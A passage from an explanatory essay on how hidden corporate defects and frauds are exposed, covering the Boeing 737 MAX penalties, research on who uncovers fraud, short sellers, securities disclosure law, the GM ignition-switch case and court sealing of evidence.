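Congress could demand documents, and the ten-second test became public at a House hearing on 30 October 2019. Boeing had given Forkner's messages to prosecutors in February 2019, before the second crash, but the FAA did not receive them until that October, so it could not act on them before the crash.

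### Investors go to court

The SEC enforced the law against misleading investors only after both crashes. In September 2022 it ordered Boeing to pay $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, to pay $1 million over statements made to investors between and after the crashes. The order did not penalize Boeing for what it had failed to tell pilots before the crashes. A month after the Lion Air crash, Boeing had assured the public that the MAX was as safe as any aircraft that had ever flown, although according to the SEC it had already concluded internally that MCAS was a safety issue and begun to redesign it. Boeing and Muilenburg settled without admitting or denying the findings.

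Shareholders also sued Boeing's directors in Delaware for failing to oversee safety. Before suing, they used a state law that lets shareholders inspect a company's records. The documents showed that the board had no committee for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. In September 2021 the judge let the central claim go ahead. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The suit revealed new facts about the board, but nearly three years after the first crash.

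Other investors began a class action in Chicago in April 2019 over what Boeing had told them about the MAX. In another case, investors sued over alleged concealment of safety problems in the fleet. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since reversed a decision to let them sue as a class, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

The victims' families could demand evidence too, but in November 2021 Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, so juries mainly had to decide how much to award. One jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer (Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

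### The criminal case

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA between November 2016 and December 2018. They agreed not to pursue the charge if the company paid about $2.5 billion and complied with the agreement for three years. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) divides the total into $1.77 billion for airlines that had lost the use of their aircraft, $500 million for the victims' families and a penalty of $243.6 million.

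In May 2024 prosecutors decided Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025, under a new administration, the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and offered a $1.1 billion deal. This covered another fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for Boeing's own safety and compliance work, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

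O'Connor dismissed the case that November, though he thought the deal did not hold Boeing accountable enough. Dozens of families asked an appeals court to revive it, while Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 others supported the deal (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). The court refused on 31 March 2026 and declined in May to rehear the matter (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026), so Boeing has no criminal conviction over the crashes.

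### Do the penalties deter?

A defender of markets can reply that Boeing's losses will make the next manufacturer more careful, though they came too late for the passengers. By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, while the Southwest discount would have cost it at most about $400 million. If those were the only sums at stake, hiding the differences would have made financial sense only if the chance of disaster was below about 2 percent.

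Probably nobody at Boeing made that calculation, because the people who approved MCAS did not think it would cause a disaster. A larger penalty would not have changed that belief. It might have persuaded them to repeat the failure analysis or take the ten-second result more seriously, but only if the managers in charge expected to pay personally. The SEC fined Muilenburg less than 2 percent of the roughly $62 million in stock and pension benefits he kept when he left Boeing.

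The best-known evidence against deterrence is an accident on 5 January 2024, when a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing's three-year agreement with prosecutors was due to expire two days later. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the families' lawyer argues that the accident exposed Boeing's failure to keep its safety promises.

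Nobody died in the blowout. Investigators found that factory workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its four bolts. As far as anyone knows, Boeing was unaware that the bolts were missing, so it was not concealing the problem. Penalties might make a company more honest with regulators without making its factories more careful. A single accident also can't show how many others the penalties prevented, but this one does suggest that paying $2.5 billion had not fixed Boeing's quality control within three years.

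### The four tests

The 737 MAX case involved several secrets, which became public at different times.

| What insiders knew | Inside record | Became public | Time to exposure | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten-second simulator result | November 2012 | October 2019 | Nearly 7 years | Congress |
| The danger of relying on one sensor | December 2015 | November 2018 | Nearly 3 years | The first crash, then the FAA's order |
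| MCAS, which Boeing left out of the manual | March 2016 | November 2018 | 2 years 7 months | Airlines' questions, then the press |
| Forkner's discovery about low speeds | November 2016 | October 2019 | 2 years 11 months | Federal investigators and Congress |
| The dead sensor alert | August 2017 | By May 2019 | Up to 1 year 9 months | The press and Boeing |

In every row of the table, serious harm preceded exposure. The existence of MCAS and its reliance on one sensor became public after 189 deaths, and the rest after 346. This was faster than the exposure of Volkswagen's cheating, which outsiders discovered by testing cars that were still on the road. But nobody outside Boeing uncovered the MAX's flaw until an aircraft had crashed. The first outside evidence came from Lion Air's flight data recorder, which divers recovered from the sea three days after the crash. Airliners carry these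 recorders because regulators require them.

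## How often do short sellers and other outsiders uncover deception?

No short seller is known to have exposed Volkswagen, Theranos or Boeing, but three famous cases can't show how often short sellers succeed. That requires collecting many cases by a fixed rule and identifying who uncovered each one. Dyck, Morse and Zingales did this for large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; published in the *Journal of Finance*, 2010).

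### Who uncovered 216 alleged frauds

They started with 2,171 lawsuits that groups of shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004. Law firms sue almost automatically when a large company's share price drops on bad news, so the list should miss few serious frauds. But many of the suits would be weak, so the researchers dropped those that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. They also kept only American companies with at least $750 million in assets. After a few further exclusions, 216 cases remained. These are alleged frauds, because companies almost always settle without admitting wrongdoing.

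For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who had started the exposure. This was not always the person who became famous for it. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

Companies revealed the problem themselves in 64 of the 216 cases, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table shows who uncovered the other 152.

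| Who uncovered the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Customers or competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
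| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The middle column counts every case equally. The right-hand column gives more weight to cases in which the company, its managers and its advisers paid more in fines and settlements, with a cap so that Enron and a few other very large cases do not dominate. The media's share nearly doubles with this weighting, probably because a journalist gains little from exposing a minor fraud at an obscure company. Dyck and colleagues' 2007 draft, which covered 230 cases, gave somewhat different percentages, including 19 percent for employees and 16 percent for industry regulators.

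Investors, analysts, customers, competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers uncovered the fraud in 39 percent of the 152 cases. Employees, journalists and industry regulators uncovered it in 43 percent, and auditors and the SEC in 17 percent. Market discipline therefore accounts for a substantial minority of the frauds that come to light, but competitors and customers together uncovered very few of them.

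The figure for short sellers is the least certain in the table. Short sellers rarely make themselves known, because a company might sue them or stop giving them information. Dyck and colleagues found only five cases credited to them in news articles. They then looked at short interest, the number of shares that investors have sold short and not yet bought back. They reassigned a case to short sellers if short interest was unusually high in the three months before the exposure, which added 17 cases. In ten of these, the company had appeared to reveal the problem itself.

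Heavy short selling shows only that some investors expected bad news, not that they exposed it. Short sellers account for about 10 percent of the 112 cases with the clearest evidence of who exposed the deception.

### Knowledge and rewards

Short sellers have the strongest financial reason to look for fraud, but employees uncover more of it. Dyck and colleagues explain this with Hayek's point that knowledge is scattered. An employee may come across the evidence during ordinary work, while a short seller has to search accounts and industry data without knowing whether there is anything to find.

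Employees usually suffer for speaking up. Of the cases in which an employee came forward by name, 82 percent involved a claim that the company had fired the employee, forced them to resign or significantly changed their job. In 45 percent of the employee cases, the whistleblower did not come forward by name.

Under an American law, people who bring forward evidence that a company has defrauded the government can receive between 15 and 30 percent of the money recovered. Successful claimants in the study collected $46.7 million on average. In health care, where many of the bills are paid by the government, employees uncovered 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for other features of the industries.

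This is good evidence that private rewards lead people to reveal secrets they already know. But the reward comes from a statute, and the same law could pay an employee who exposed a fraud by a ministry's supplier. It would not have paid a Volkswagen engineer for exposing the company's deception of drivers and regulators unless the government had also lost money.

### Mostly false accounts

About 58 percent of the 152 cases involved companies that had to correct their accounts or had similar accounting problems, according to Dyck and colleagues. In most of the others, companies had withheld important information from investors or made misleading forecasts.

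A few of the cases concerned technology. In one, Ascend Communications, a network equipment maker, announced it would ship a faster modem before a competitor did, despite strong indications, including from its own supplier, that this was impossible. A columnist at the San Francisco Chronicle uncovered the deception.

The selection rules also excluded at least one case involving physical danger. After fires and mechanical failures on several of its ships, the cruise company Carnival lost 41 percent of its share value in a month. Shareholders alleged that it had broken safety rules and played down the problems. Carnival settled for $3.4 million, but Dyck and colleagues left the case out because the company would have wanted to avoid the publicity whether or not the claim was true. This rule is sensible for a study of fraud, but makes the study a poorer guide to dangerous products.

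The sample also could not include a foreign company such as Volkswagen or a private one such as Theranos. If a flaw harms only third parties and never affects the share price, shareholders have no reason to sue, so the case never enters the database. The percentages therefore describe who catches large listed companies deceiving investors, and may be quite different for companies deceiving passengers or patients.

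### The frauds nobody finds

A list of exposed frauds can't show how many stayed hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that number using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor and one of the five largest auditing firms in the United States. About a fifth of large listed American companies were Andersen clients in 2001 and had to find a new auditor. The new auditors had strong reason to check the books carefully, and journalists and short sellers were searching the same companies for frauds like Enron's.

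The method needs two assumptions. Andersen's clients must have cheated as often as other companies before the collapse, and the extra scrutiny afterwards must have exposed all of the cheating among them. The normal rate of detection is then a simple ratio:

detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

Suppose 12 in every 100 companies commit fraud. If investigators catch all 12 in every 100 former Andersen clients but only four in every 100 other companies, normal scrutiny catches a third of frauds.

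The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, so that fear of the new scrutiny could not have affected the decision to cheat. They calculated the ratio for four kinds of misconduct:

| Kind of misconduct | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors brought to light | 29% |
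| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 34% |
| Securities fraud of all kinds | 47% |
| Accounting cases that the SEC pursued | 52% |

The paper's best estimate of the detection rate is 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 45 percent. This estimate combines the top two rows, because new auditors were most likely to notice those kinds of misconduct. If about a third of frauds are detected, roughly one large listed American company in ten commits securities fraud in a typical year.

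If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the true detection rate is lower. In the example above, suppose 18 in every 100 companies had cheated, and investigators had caught only 12 of the 18 cheaters among every 100 Andersen clients. Normal scrutiny would then have caught four in 18, or 22 percent.

The more serious concern is that if Andersen's clients really were more dishonest, Dyck and colleagues have overstated how much fraud stays hidden. They compared the two groups on eight measures of actual or likely misconduct before the collapse and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. When they repeated the main comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for frauds that auditors revealed is based on only 21 cases, but the estimate for corrected accounts is based on 168 and is nearly the same.

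This partly fills a gap in the comparison with the Soviet Union, since many concealments at American companies evidently succeed too. But the one-third figure applies to accounts, which a new auditor can recheck. Rechecking the books would not have revealed Volkswagen's defeat device or Boeing's reliance on one sensor, and there is no comparable estimate for technical failures.

### Why slow secrets attract few short sellers

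Short sellers have to be right about when a fault will come out as well as whether it exists. Suppose a share costs 100 and an investor suspects that the company's product has a hidden fault. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the fault will come out and the price will fall to 70. Otherwise, the price will rise by 10 a year until she gives up. Borrowing the share costs another 10 a year.

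If the matter is settled after one year, the short seller has a 60 percent chance of gaining 30 and a 40 percent chance of losing 10, and pays 10 for the loan either way. Her expected gain is 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 10 − 10 = 4. If it takes two years, the possible loss and the borrowing cost both double, and her expected gain falls to 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 − 20 = −10. In general, the expected gain after *t* years is 18 − 14*t*.

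| Time until the matter is settled | Expected gain per share |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 16.8 |
| 1 year | 4 |
| 16 months | −0.7 |
| 2 years | −10 |

The short seller is as confident about the fault in the bottom row as in the top row, but the trade goes from profitable to unprofitable. It breaks even with a wait of a little over 15 months, slightly less than the 16 months a short seller of Volkswagen would have needed. Volkswagen's shares fell further than the shares in this example, so shorting them could still have been profitable.

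The calculation also leaves out the risk that a short seller runs out of money. A share price can rise without limit, and lenders demand more collateral as it rises. An investor who had shorted Boeing before the first crash might have had to close the trade at a loss before the second.

An investor can improve her odds by waiting to short the shares until exposure seems close, but waiting does nothing to speed up exposure. Activist short sellers instead publish what they know as soon as they have sold the shares short. If publishing settles the matter within a month, the expected gain is four times what it would be after a year.

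### What short sellers seem to know

In *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (2010), Jonathan Karpoff and Xiaoxia Lou studied companies that the SEC had disciplined for misrepresenting their accounts, looking for signs that short sellers had detected the misconduct early. Short interest was abnormally high before the public learned of the misconduct and rose steadily over the preceding 19 months, especially in the more serious cases. Misconduct also came to light sooner at companies with more short selling.

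Some investors do anticipate trouble, but it is less clear that they speed up its exposure. They may choose companies whose secrets are about to come out anyway, as the worked example suggests they should.

A government experiment offered a way to separate the two explanations. Between 2005 and 2007 the SEC lifted restrictions on short selling while a share's price was falling for about a third of the companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large and medium-sized American companies. It chose them without regard to their honesty, so any later difference between the groups could be due to easier short selling. Vivian Fang, Allen Huang and Karpoff reported in *Short Selling and Earnings Management* (2016) that the chosen companies manipulated their reported earnings less during the experiment and returned to earlier levels of manipulation when it ended. These companies were also more likely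 to be caught for frauds that had begun before the experiment.

That evidence is weaker because many other researchers used the same experiment to look for effects on different outcomes. By the usual standard, a test has a 5 percent chance of finding an effect where none exists. If researchers test 50 unrelated outcomes and easier short selling affects none of them, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will appear to show an effect. In *Reusing Natural Experiments* (2023), Davidson Heath and colleagues adjusted for this problem and concluded that many published results from the experiment may be false positives.

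Their criticism means the fraud result needs support from other evidence, but it doesn't prove the result wrong. The experiment also changed only a minor restriction. Investors could still short the other companies, though less easily, so the experiment can't show what would happen without short sellers.

### Nikola's rolling lorry

Short sellers' clearest success against a false technical claim involved Nikola, an American company developing electric and hydrogen lorries. In December 2016 its founder, Trevor Milton, presented a prototype he described as fully functional. In January 2018 the company published a video of it travelling along a road. The lorry could not move under its own power, so staff had taken it to the top of a slope and let it roll down.

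Nikola went public in June 2020. Bloomberg reported that month that the prototype had not worked when Milton presented it. On 10 September Hindenburg Research, an activist short seller, published a long report that said the lorry in Nikola's video had been rolling down a slope. Nikola replied that it had never claimed the lorry was moving under its own power. Milton resigned within two weeks. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Nikola filed for bankruptcy in February 2025, and President Trump pardoned Milton the following month.

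The deception lasted three years and nine months after the presentation, but only three months after Nikola listed on the stock market. As with Theranos, nobody could sell Nikola's shares short while it was private. Once it was listed, Hindenburg could profit from exposing the deception.

Hindenburg relied heavily on people who had worked with Nikola and had messages and photographs, rather than on the company's accounts, to work out the trick. Short sellers can therefore make insiders more effective by checking their evidence, publishing it and taking on some of the legal risk. General Motors had access to Nikola as a prospective partner, yet it announced a deal to take an 11 percent stake two days before Hindenburg's report.

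Nikola was also an unusually good target. It had hardly any revenue, so its value depended on whether people believed in its technology. A fault in one product of a large, profitable company would usually move its share price much less.

### False alarms and small firms

Activist short sellers can profit from a false report as well as a true one if they buy the shares back before others notice that it is false. In *Short and Distort* (2020), Joshua Mitts examined 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on listed companies. Share prices tended to fall after an attack and then rebound sharply. He thought the most likely explanation was that some authors were manipulating the price.

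Short sellers who publish under their own names have a reputation to protect, but there are few of them. Hindenburg's founder, Nathan Anderson, announced in January 2025 that he was closing the firm, and said that no particular threat had led him to do so. Much of these short sellers' work on fraudulent technology companies had depended on his small firm, which he could close whenever he chose.

### Wirecard and the German regulator

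Wirecard, a German payments company, deceived investors about its accounts rather than its technology, but its case shows how much short sellers depend on the state. The Financial Times began questioning Wirecard's finances in 2015. In February 2016, short sellers using the name Zatarra published a report accusing the company of fraud. The shares fell but recovered, and by September 2018 they had risen to more than four times their price before the report. Anyone who had shorted them in 2016 and held on would have lost an enormous amount of money, even though the accusation was correct.

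In early 2019 the Financial Times published new allegations about Wirecard, based partly on documents from an insider in Singapore. That February BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, responded by banning new short positions in the company for two months, because it feared a loss of confidence in the market. In April it filed a criminal complaint against several short sellers and two of the newspaper's journalists, whom it suspected of manipulating the share price.

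Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after its auditor could not confirm that €1.9 billion of its cash existed. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of the journalists that September.

Although Wirecard was a private company rather than a state enterprise, the German financial regulator, BaFin, mistook warnings about it for an attack on the market, partly because the people giving them stood to gain. Short sellers look for fraud because they can profit from exposing it, but that also gives officials a reason to distrust them. A regulator that distrusts short sellers can block this source of warnings for a time. In Wirecard's case, the Financial Times kept publishing and the auditor eventually refused to approve the accounts.

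### Challenger and the price of a rare disaster

Share prices can also convey information without a published report. On 28 January 1986 the American space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Four listed companies had made its main parts or prepared it for flight: Lockheed, Martin Marietta, Rockwell International and Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets.

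*The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (2003), by Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin, reconstructs that day's trading. Shares in all four companies fell within minutes. So many people wanted to sell Morton Thiokol that the exchange briefly stopped trading in it. By the end of the day its shares had fallen about 12 percent, while the others had fallen around 3 percent or less. Months later a presidential commission confirmed that a seal in one of Morton Thiokol's boosters had failed.

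The result is striking, but a random guess among four companies would have been right a quarter of the time. Maloney and Mulherin also could not establish which informed traders had moved the price, or how.

The market gave no warning before the Challenger launch, although people inside Morton Thiokol did. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer there, wrote to a vice-president that lives could be lost if the seals failed. On the evening before the launch, he and other engineers argued against it because cold weather would stiffen the rubber seals, but their managers overruled them. The engineers could not lawfully have traded on what they knew, because American law generally forbids insiders to profit from important information that the company has not made public.

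Even if every investor had read Boisjoly's memo, the company's share price might have moved very little. Suppose they had thought there was a 4 percent chance that the next launch would end in a disaster that killed the crew, and had expected such a disaster to reduce the company's value by 12 percent. The expected loss would have been about half of one percent, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement in a share price.

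## Do disclosure rules and lawsuits bring defects out or keep them hidden?

American securities law requires listed companies to disclose some bad news, so investors don't have to infer all of it from share prices. But companies mostly have to disclose only what is material, and a danger like Morton Thiokol's seals may not qualify.

### What counts as material

The Supreme Court held in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976) that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would very likely consider it important, because it would significantly change the "total mix" of available information. For events that may never happen, the Court held in Basic v. Levinson (1988) that judges should weigh both how likely the event is and how much it would matter.

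Managers of a large company can make a reasonable case for not telling investors about a deadly defect, because the resulting lawsuits may cost little compared with its profit. Suppose a car maker that earns $4 billion a year learns that a faulty part will kill about 20 people a year. If half the families work out the cause and sue, and the company settles for $5 million each, the flaw costs $50 million a year, or 1.25 percent of profit. Accountants often treat anything below 5 percent as immaterial, meaning too small to matter to investors. By that rule, the company would not have to tell investors about the part unless it killed 80 people a year. At a company earning $100 million, the same flaw would take half the profit and would clearly be material. The SEC's staff warned in 1999 that companies cannot rely on a percentage alone, and a court might decide that investors would want to know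 about such a deadly flaw even at the larger company.

The materiality test is also slightly circular. Much of the financial damage from a hidden defect comes only if somebody exposes it, so the better a company hides a defect, the easier it is to argue that the defect is immaterial. If exposure would cost $2 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion when the chance of exposure is 50 percent, but only $40 million when it is 2 percent.

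### Silence and half-truths

Investors cannot always sue when a company keeps a material fact from them. Most private suits rely on Rule 10b-5(b), which bans false statements and omissions that make a company's other statements misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that silence alone does not break the rule. Macquarie owned terminals that stored heavy fuel oil, and it had not discussed a new international limit on sulphur in ship fuel that threatened demand for that oil. In 2018 it announced a drop in storage contracts, and its shares fell 41 percent. Moab, an investor, argued that SEC regulations had required Macquarie to disclose known trends likely to affect its income.

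The justices ruled unanimously that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) merely because a company broke such a requirement. They must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. A car maker that knows its brakes are faulty is therefore safer from these suits if it says nothing about them than if it praises them. The SEC likewise penalised Boeing for assuring investors that the 737 MAX was safe.

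Under the ruling, the SEC can still punish companies that leave out required information, and investors can still sue over required facts missing from the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public. Otherwise, the ruling gives companies a reason to say less about safety. In Grossman's model, buyers punish silence by assuming the worst. If investors fail to do so, they cannot rely on a Rule 10b-5(b) suit to punish the silence instead.

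### Risks that have already happened

Listed companies must describe the main risks they face, and they usually write that something "could" or "may" go wrong. Courts disagree about whether that wording is misleading when the problem has already occurred.

In March 2018 Google discovered that a bug in Google+, its social network, had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users to outside software developers. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors that privacy failures could harm the business, and in its next two quarterly reports it told them that those risks had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug that October. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed investors to sue, reasoning that a warning that something might happen can mislead people if it has already happened. Alphabet later agreed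 to pay $350 million.

In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that improper access to users' data could damage its reputation. It already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of users without their consent. Facebook argued that risk warnings concern the future, and that no sensible reader would take "could" to mean that nothing had gone wrong before. Investors replied that it is misleading to describe a risk as merely possible when it has already happened. The Ninth Circuit sided with the investors in 2023. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but dismissed it two weeks later without deciding the question. The Sixth Circuit had sided with the company in a 2015 case about tainted chicken at Yum! Brands' restaurants in China, so whether such a warning can be misleading still depends on where investors sue.

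The investors have the better argument when a company already knows of a specific failure, because "could" suggests that it doesn't. But newspapers uncovered both failures, and the lawsuits came after the shares fell. Since 1995 federal law has generally barred investors from discovery until a judge decides that their complaint is strong enough to proceed, so they need good evidence of deception before they can demand any documents. That helps explain why Dyck, Morse and Zingales credited law firms with exposing only about 3 percent of the frauds they studied.

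### The General Motors ignition switch

People injured by a product face no such bar, and can usually use discovery to obtain the maker's test results and emails once their suit is under way. The best-known example involves General Motors (GM).

In about 2.6 million of GM's small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, the ignition key turned too easily. A pothole, a heavy key ring or the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position. This shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes, and the front airbags might not inflate in a crash.

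GM engineers knew before the ignition switch went into production in 2002 that it turned too easily, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (2015). A prototype had fallen short of GM's own specification in tests, but the engineer in charge, Raymond DeGiorgio, approved the switch. The manager of the Cobalt's engineering programme stalled the car during testing when he bumped the key with his knee, according to a complaint published by the law firm Beasley Allen (2014). Journalists reported similar stalls in 2005. GM assured the public that the stalls were not a safety problem and rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. It sent dealers a bulletin advising customers to remove heavy items from their key rings. A congressman noted at a 2014 hearing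 that the bulletin avoided the word "stalling" because GM feared customers would associate it with danger (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016).

GM later hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why it had taken so long to recall the cars. *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014) explains that the engineers who investigated the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key also disabled the airbags. So they treated the switch as an inconvenience and debated whether a repair was worth the money.

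In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so anyone who looked up the part would have thought all the cars had the same switch. As a result, GM's investigators could not explain for years why airbags failed much less often in cars from model year 2008 onwards. When they asked DeGiorgio whether he had changed the switch, he said he had not.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, missed the connection too. In 2007 one of its crash reports suggested that movement of the ignition switch might have kept a Cobalt's airbags from inflating. The head of its defects assessment division proposed an investigation, but a panel turned him down. NHTSA's acting head told the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2014 that the agency's data had not shown the Cobalt to be unusual enough. Car makers sent NHTSA counts of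 warranty claims without the reasons for them, so the agency could not see that more than 130 of GM's claims described drivers knocking the key or potholes jolting it.

### What the Meltons' expert found

Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 after her Cobalt lost power and crossed into another lane. Her parents sued GM. Their lawyer, who ran a one-man firm, hired an engineer who X-rayed two switches, took them apart and found that they differed. DeGiorgio denied under oath that he had approved a change. GM's outside lawyers called the finding a "bombshell", according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

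Valukas found that GM's staff understood only then, in 2013, that someone had changed the switch, and that they took another ten months to recall the Cobalt. GM settled with the Meltons in the meantime. On 7 February 2014 it reported to NHTSA a defect in 619,122 cars, according to NHTSA's *Special Order* (2014), and it soon extended the recall to more than two million. GM acknowledged 15 deaths. The compensation fund it set up, run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015).

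Anyone could have bought two switches and compared them, but the lawsuit gave an outsider a reason to pay for the comparison. It also put the engineer's denial under oath, which made the result so damaging. The case supports the argument for markets because a small law firm that stood to earn a fee found what both a large manufacturer and its regulator had missed.

But discovery did not produce everything. ABA Journal reports that documents given to Congress showed DeGiorgio had told the switch's manufacturer to modify it. The Meltons then revived their case. GM is also an imperfect example of a private company, because the American government rescued it in 2009 and owned shares in it until December 2013.

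The defect took about 12 years to come out, counting from when DeGiorgio approved a switch he knew was too weak. Prosecutors charged GM with hiding the danger for a shorter period, from the spring of 2012, when its staff knew the switch could disable the airbags, until February 2014. The law required GM to report a safety defect within five days, but GM took about 20 months. Meanwhile, its dealers sold used cars with the faulty switch and certified them as safe.

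People still disagree about how much of the delay was deliberate. Valukas, whose firm already worked for GM, blamed incompetence and neglect. The Meltons' lawyers called it a cover-up. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* objected that GM had long known that stalling was dangerous, having lost a court case on that point. On the available evidence, one engineer hid the weak switch from his colleagues, and GM did not understand its effect on the airbags until 2012, when it concealed the problem. GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect and paid $900 million, and prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal charges. NHTSA had already fined GM the maximum of $35 million, which was less than 1 percent of GM's 2013 income.

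### How courts keep secrets

The Meltons' second suit also ended in a settlement. Their lawyers declined to reveal the evidence they had obtained because it was under seal, according to Gardner Web's *Lawyers Say GM Covered Up Ignition-Switch Defect*.

Most of what companies hand over in discovery never becomes public. Before discovery begins, the judge usually issues a protective order that forbids the other side from sharing confidential documents. The public can normally see a document only if one side files it with the court to support an argument or uses it at trial. Even then, a party can ask the judge to seal the filing. Because most cases settle before trial, a sealed document may stay secret indefinitely.

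Reuters tried to measure how often sealing court evidence hides dangers, and its reporters explained the method to Congress in *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion* (2019). They used software to analyze 90 million court actions in 3.2 million federal civil suits filed between 2006 and 2016, and found sealed material in at least 65 percent of product-liability cases. They then read the dockets of 115 of the largest groups of such cases from the previous 20 years, which together covered nearly 250,000 claims of death or injury. *How Plaintiff Lawyers Help Corporate America Keep its Secrets* (2019), also by Reuters, reports that judges let litigants seal evidence relevant to health or safety in 55 of the 115 groups. The judges gave no reason in 85 percent of these.

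The reporters could not read the sealed evidence, so they judged its relevance from passages left visible and descriptions in other filings. They may have included some harmless evidence and missed cases where no public document described what was hidden. Their claim that hundreds of thousands of people died or were seriously injured after judges sealed evidence is weaker, because it doesn't show how many would have been safe if the evidence had been public.

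*Sealing Order Reform* (Engstrom, Engstrom and Gelbach, 2026), a later academic study of more than two million federal civil cases of all kinds, supports the finding that judges rarely resist requests to seal. Judges granted about 90 percent of the requests, and about three-quarters were unopposed. Most federal appeals courts require a "compelling" reason for sealing, but of the roughly 600 orders that the researchers read closely, about half cited no legal standard.

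The delays can be longer than in any of the Soviet cases. According to Levine and Girion, one judge after another, beginning in the early 1980s, sealed evidence that Remington's Model 700 hunting rifle could fire without warning. A Missouri judge refused in 2014, and the documents showed that Remington had known about the trigger defect since the late 1940s. By then people had blamed nearly 200 deaths on the defect. Journalists had reported on the rifle earlier, but the company's own records stayed hidden for more than 60 years.

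Secrecy can keep evidence from regulators as well as the public. Esquire Solutions' *Why secrecy matters in product liability* reports that when NHTSA examined a Goodyear tyre linked to fatal crashes, the agency said protective orders and settlements had prevented injured people from sending it the evidence from their lawsuits.

Arbitration avoids a public court file. Many contracts require customers or employees to take disputes to a private arbitrator, usually with less discovery and no public hearing. This matters more for online services that require users to accept the company's terms than for car crashes, where an injured pedestrian has signed no contract.

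Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, and much of the material that lawyers prepare for litigation. A federal judge in New York let GM withhold Valukas's interview notes, though GM had to name the witnesses (*In re General Motors LLC*, S.D.N.Y. 2015). Plaintiffs can still question those witnesses about the facts, but they have to work out for themselves what to ask. Without privilege, though, companies might never commission such investigations, and employees would be less frank in them.

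### The price of silence

In *Hush money* (1999), Daughety and Reinganum modelled a plaintiff negotiating with a company that may have injured other people too. The company knows whether it was at fault and whether there are other victims, but the plaintiff does not. She can offer the company a public settlement and a confidential one. A public settlement might alert other victims, so the company may pay extra for confidentiality, which gives her a reason to agree to it.

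Suppose a customer has a $1 million claim against a company over a hidden defect, and ten other people have the same claim. If she settles publicly, five of them will learn of it and collect $1 million each, but only one will if she settles secretly. The company therefore saves $4 million if she keeps quiet, and it might give her half of that to do so.

| | Public settlement | Secret settlement |
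|---|---|---|
| First plaintiff receives | $1 million | $3 million |
| Other victims receive | $5 million | $1 million |
| Company pays | $6 million | $4 million |

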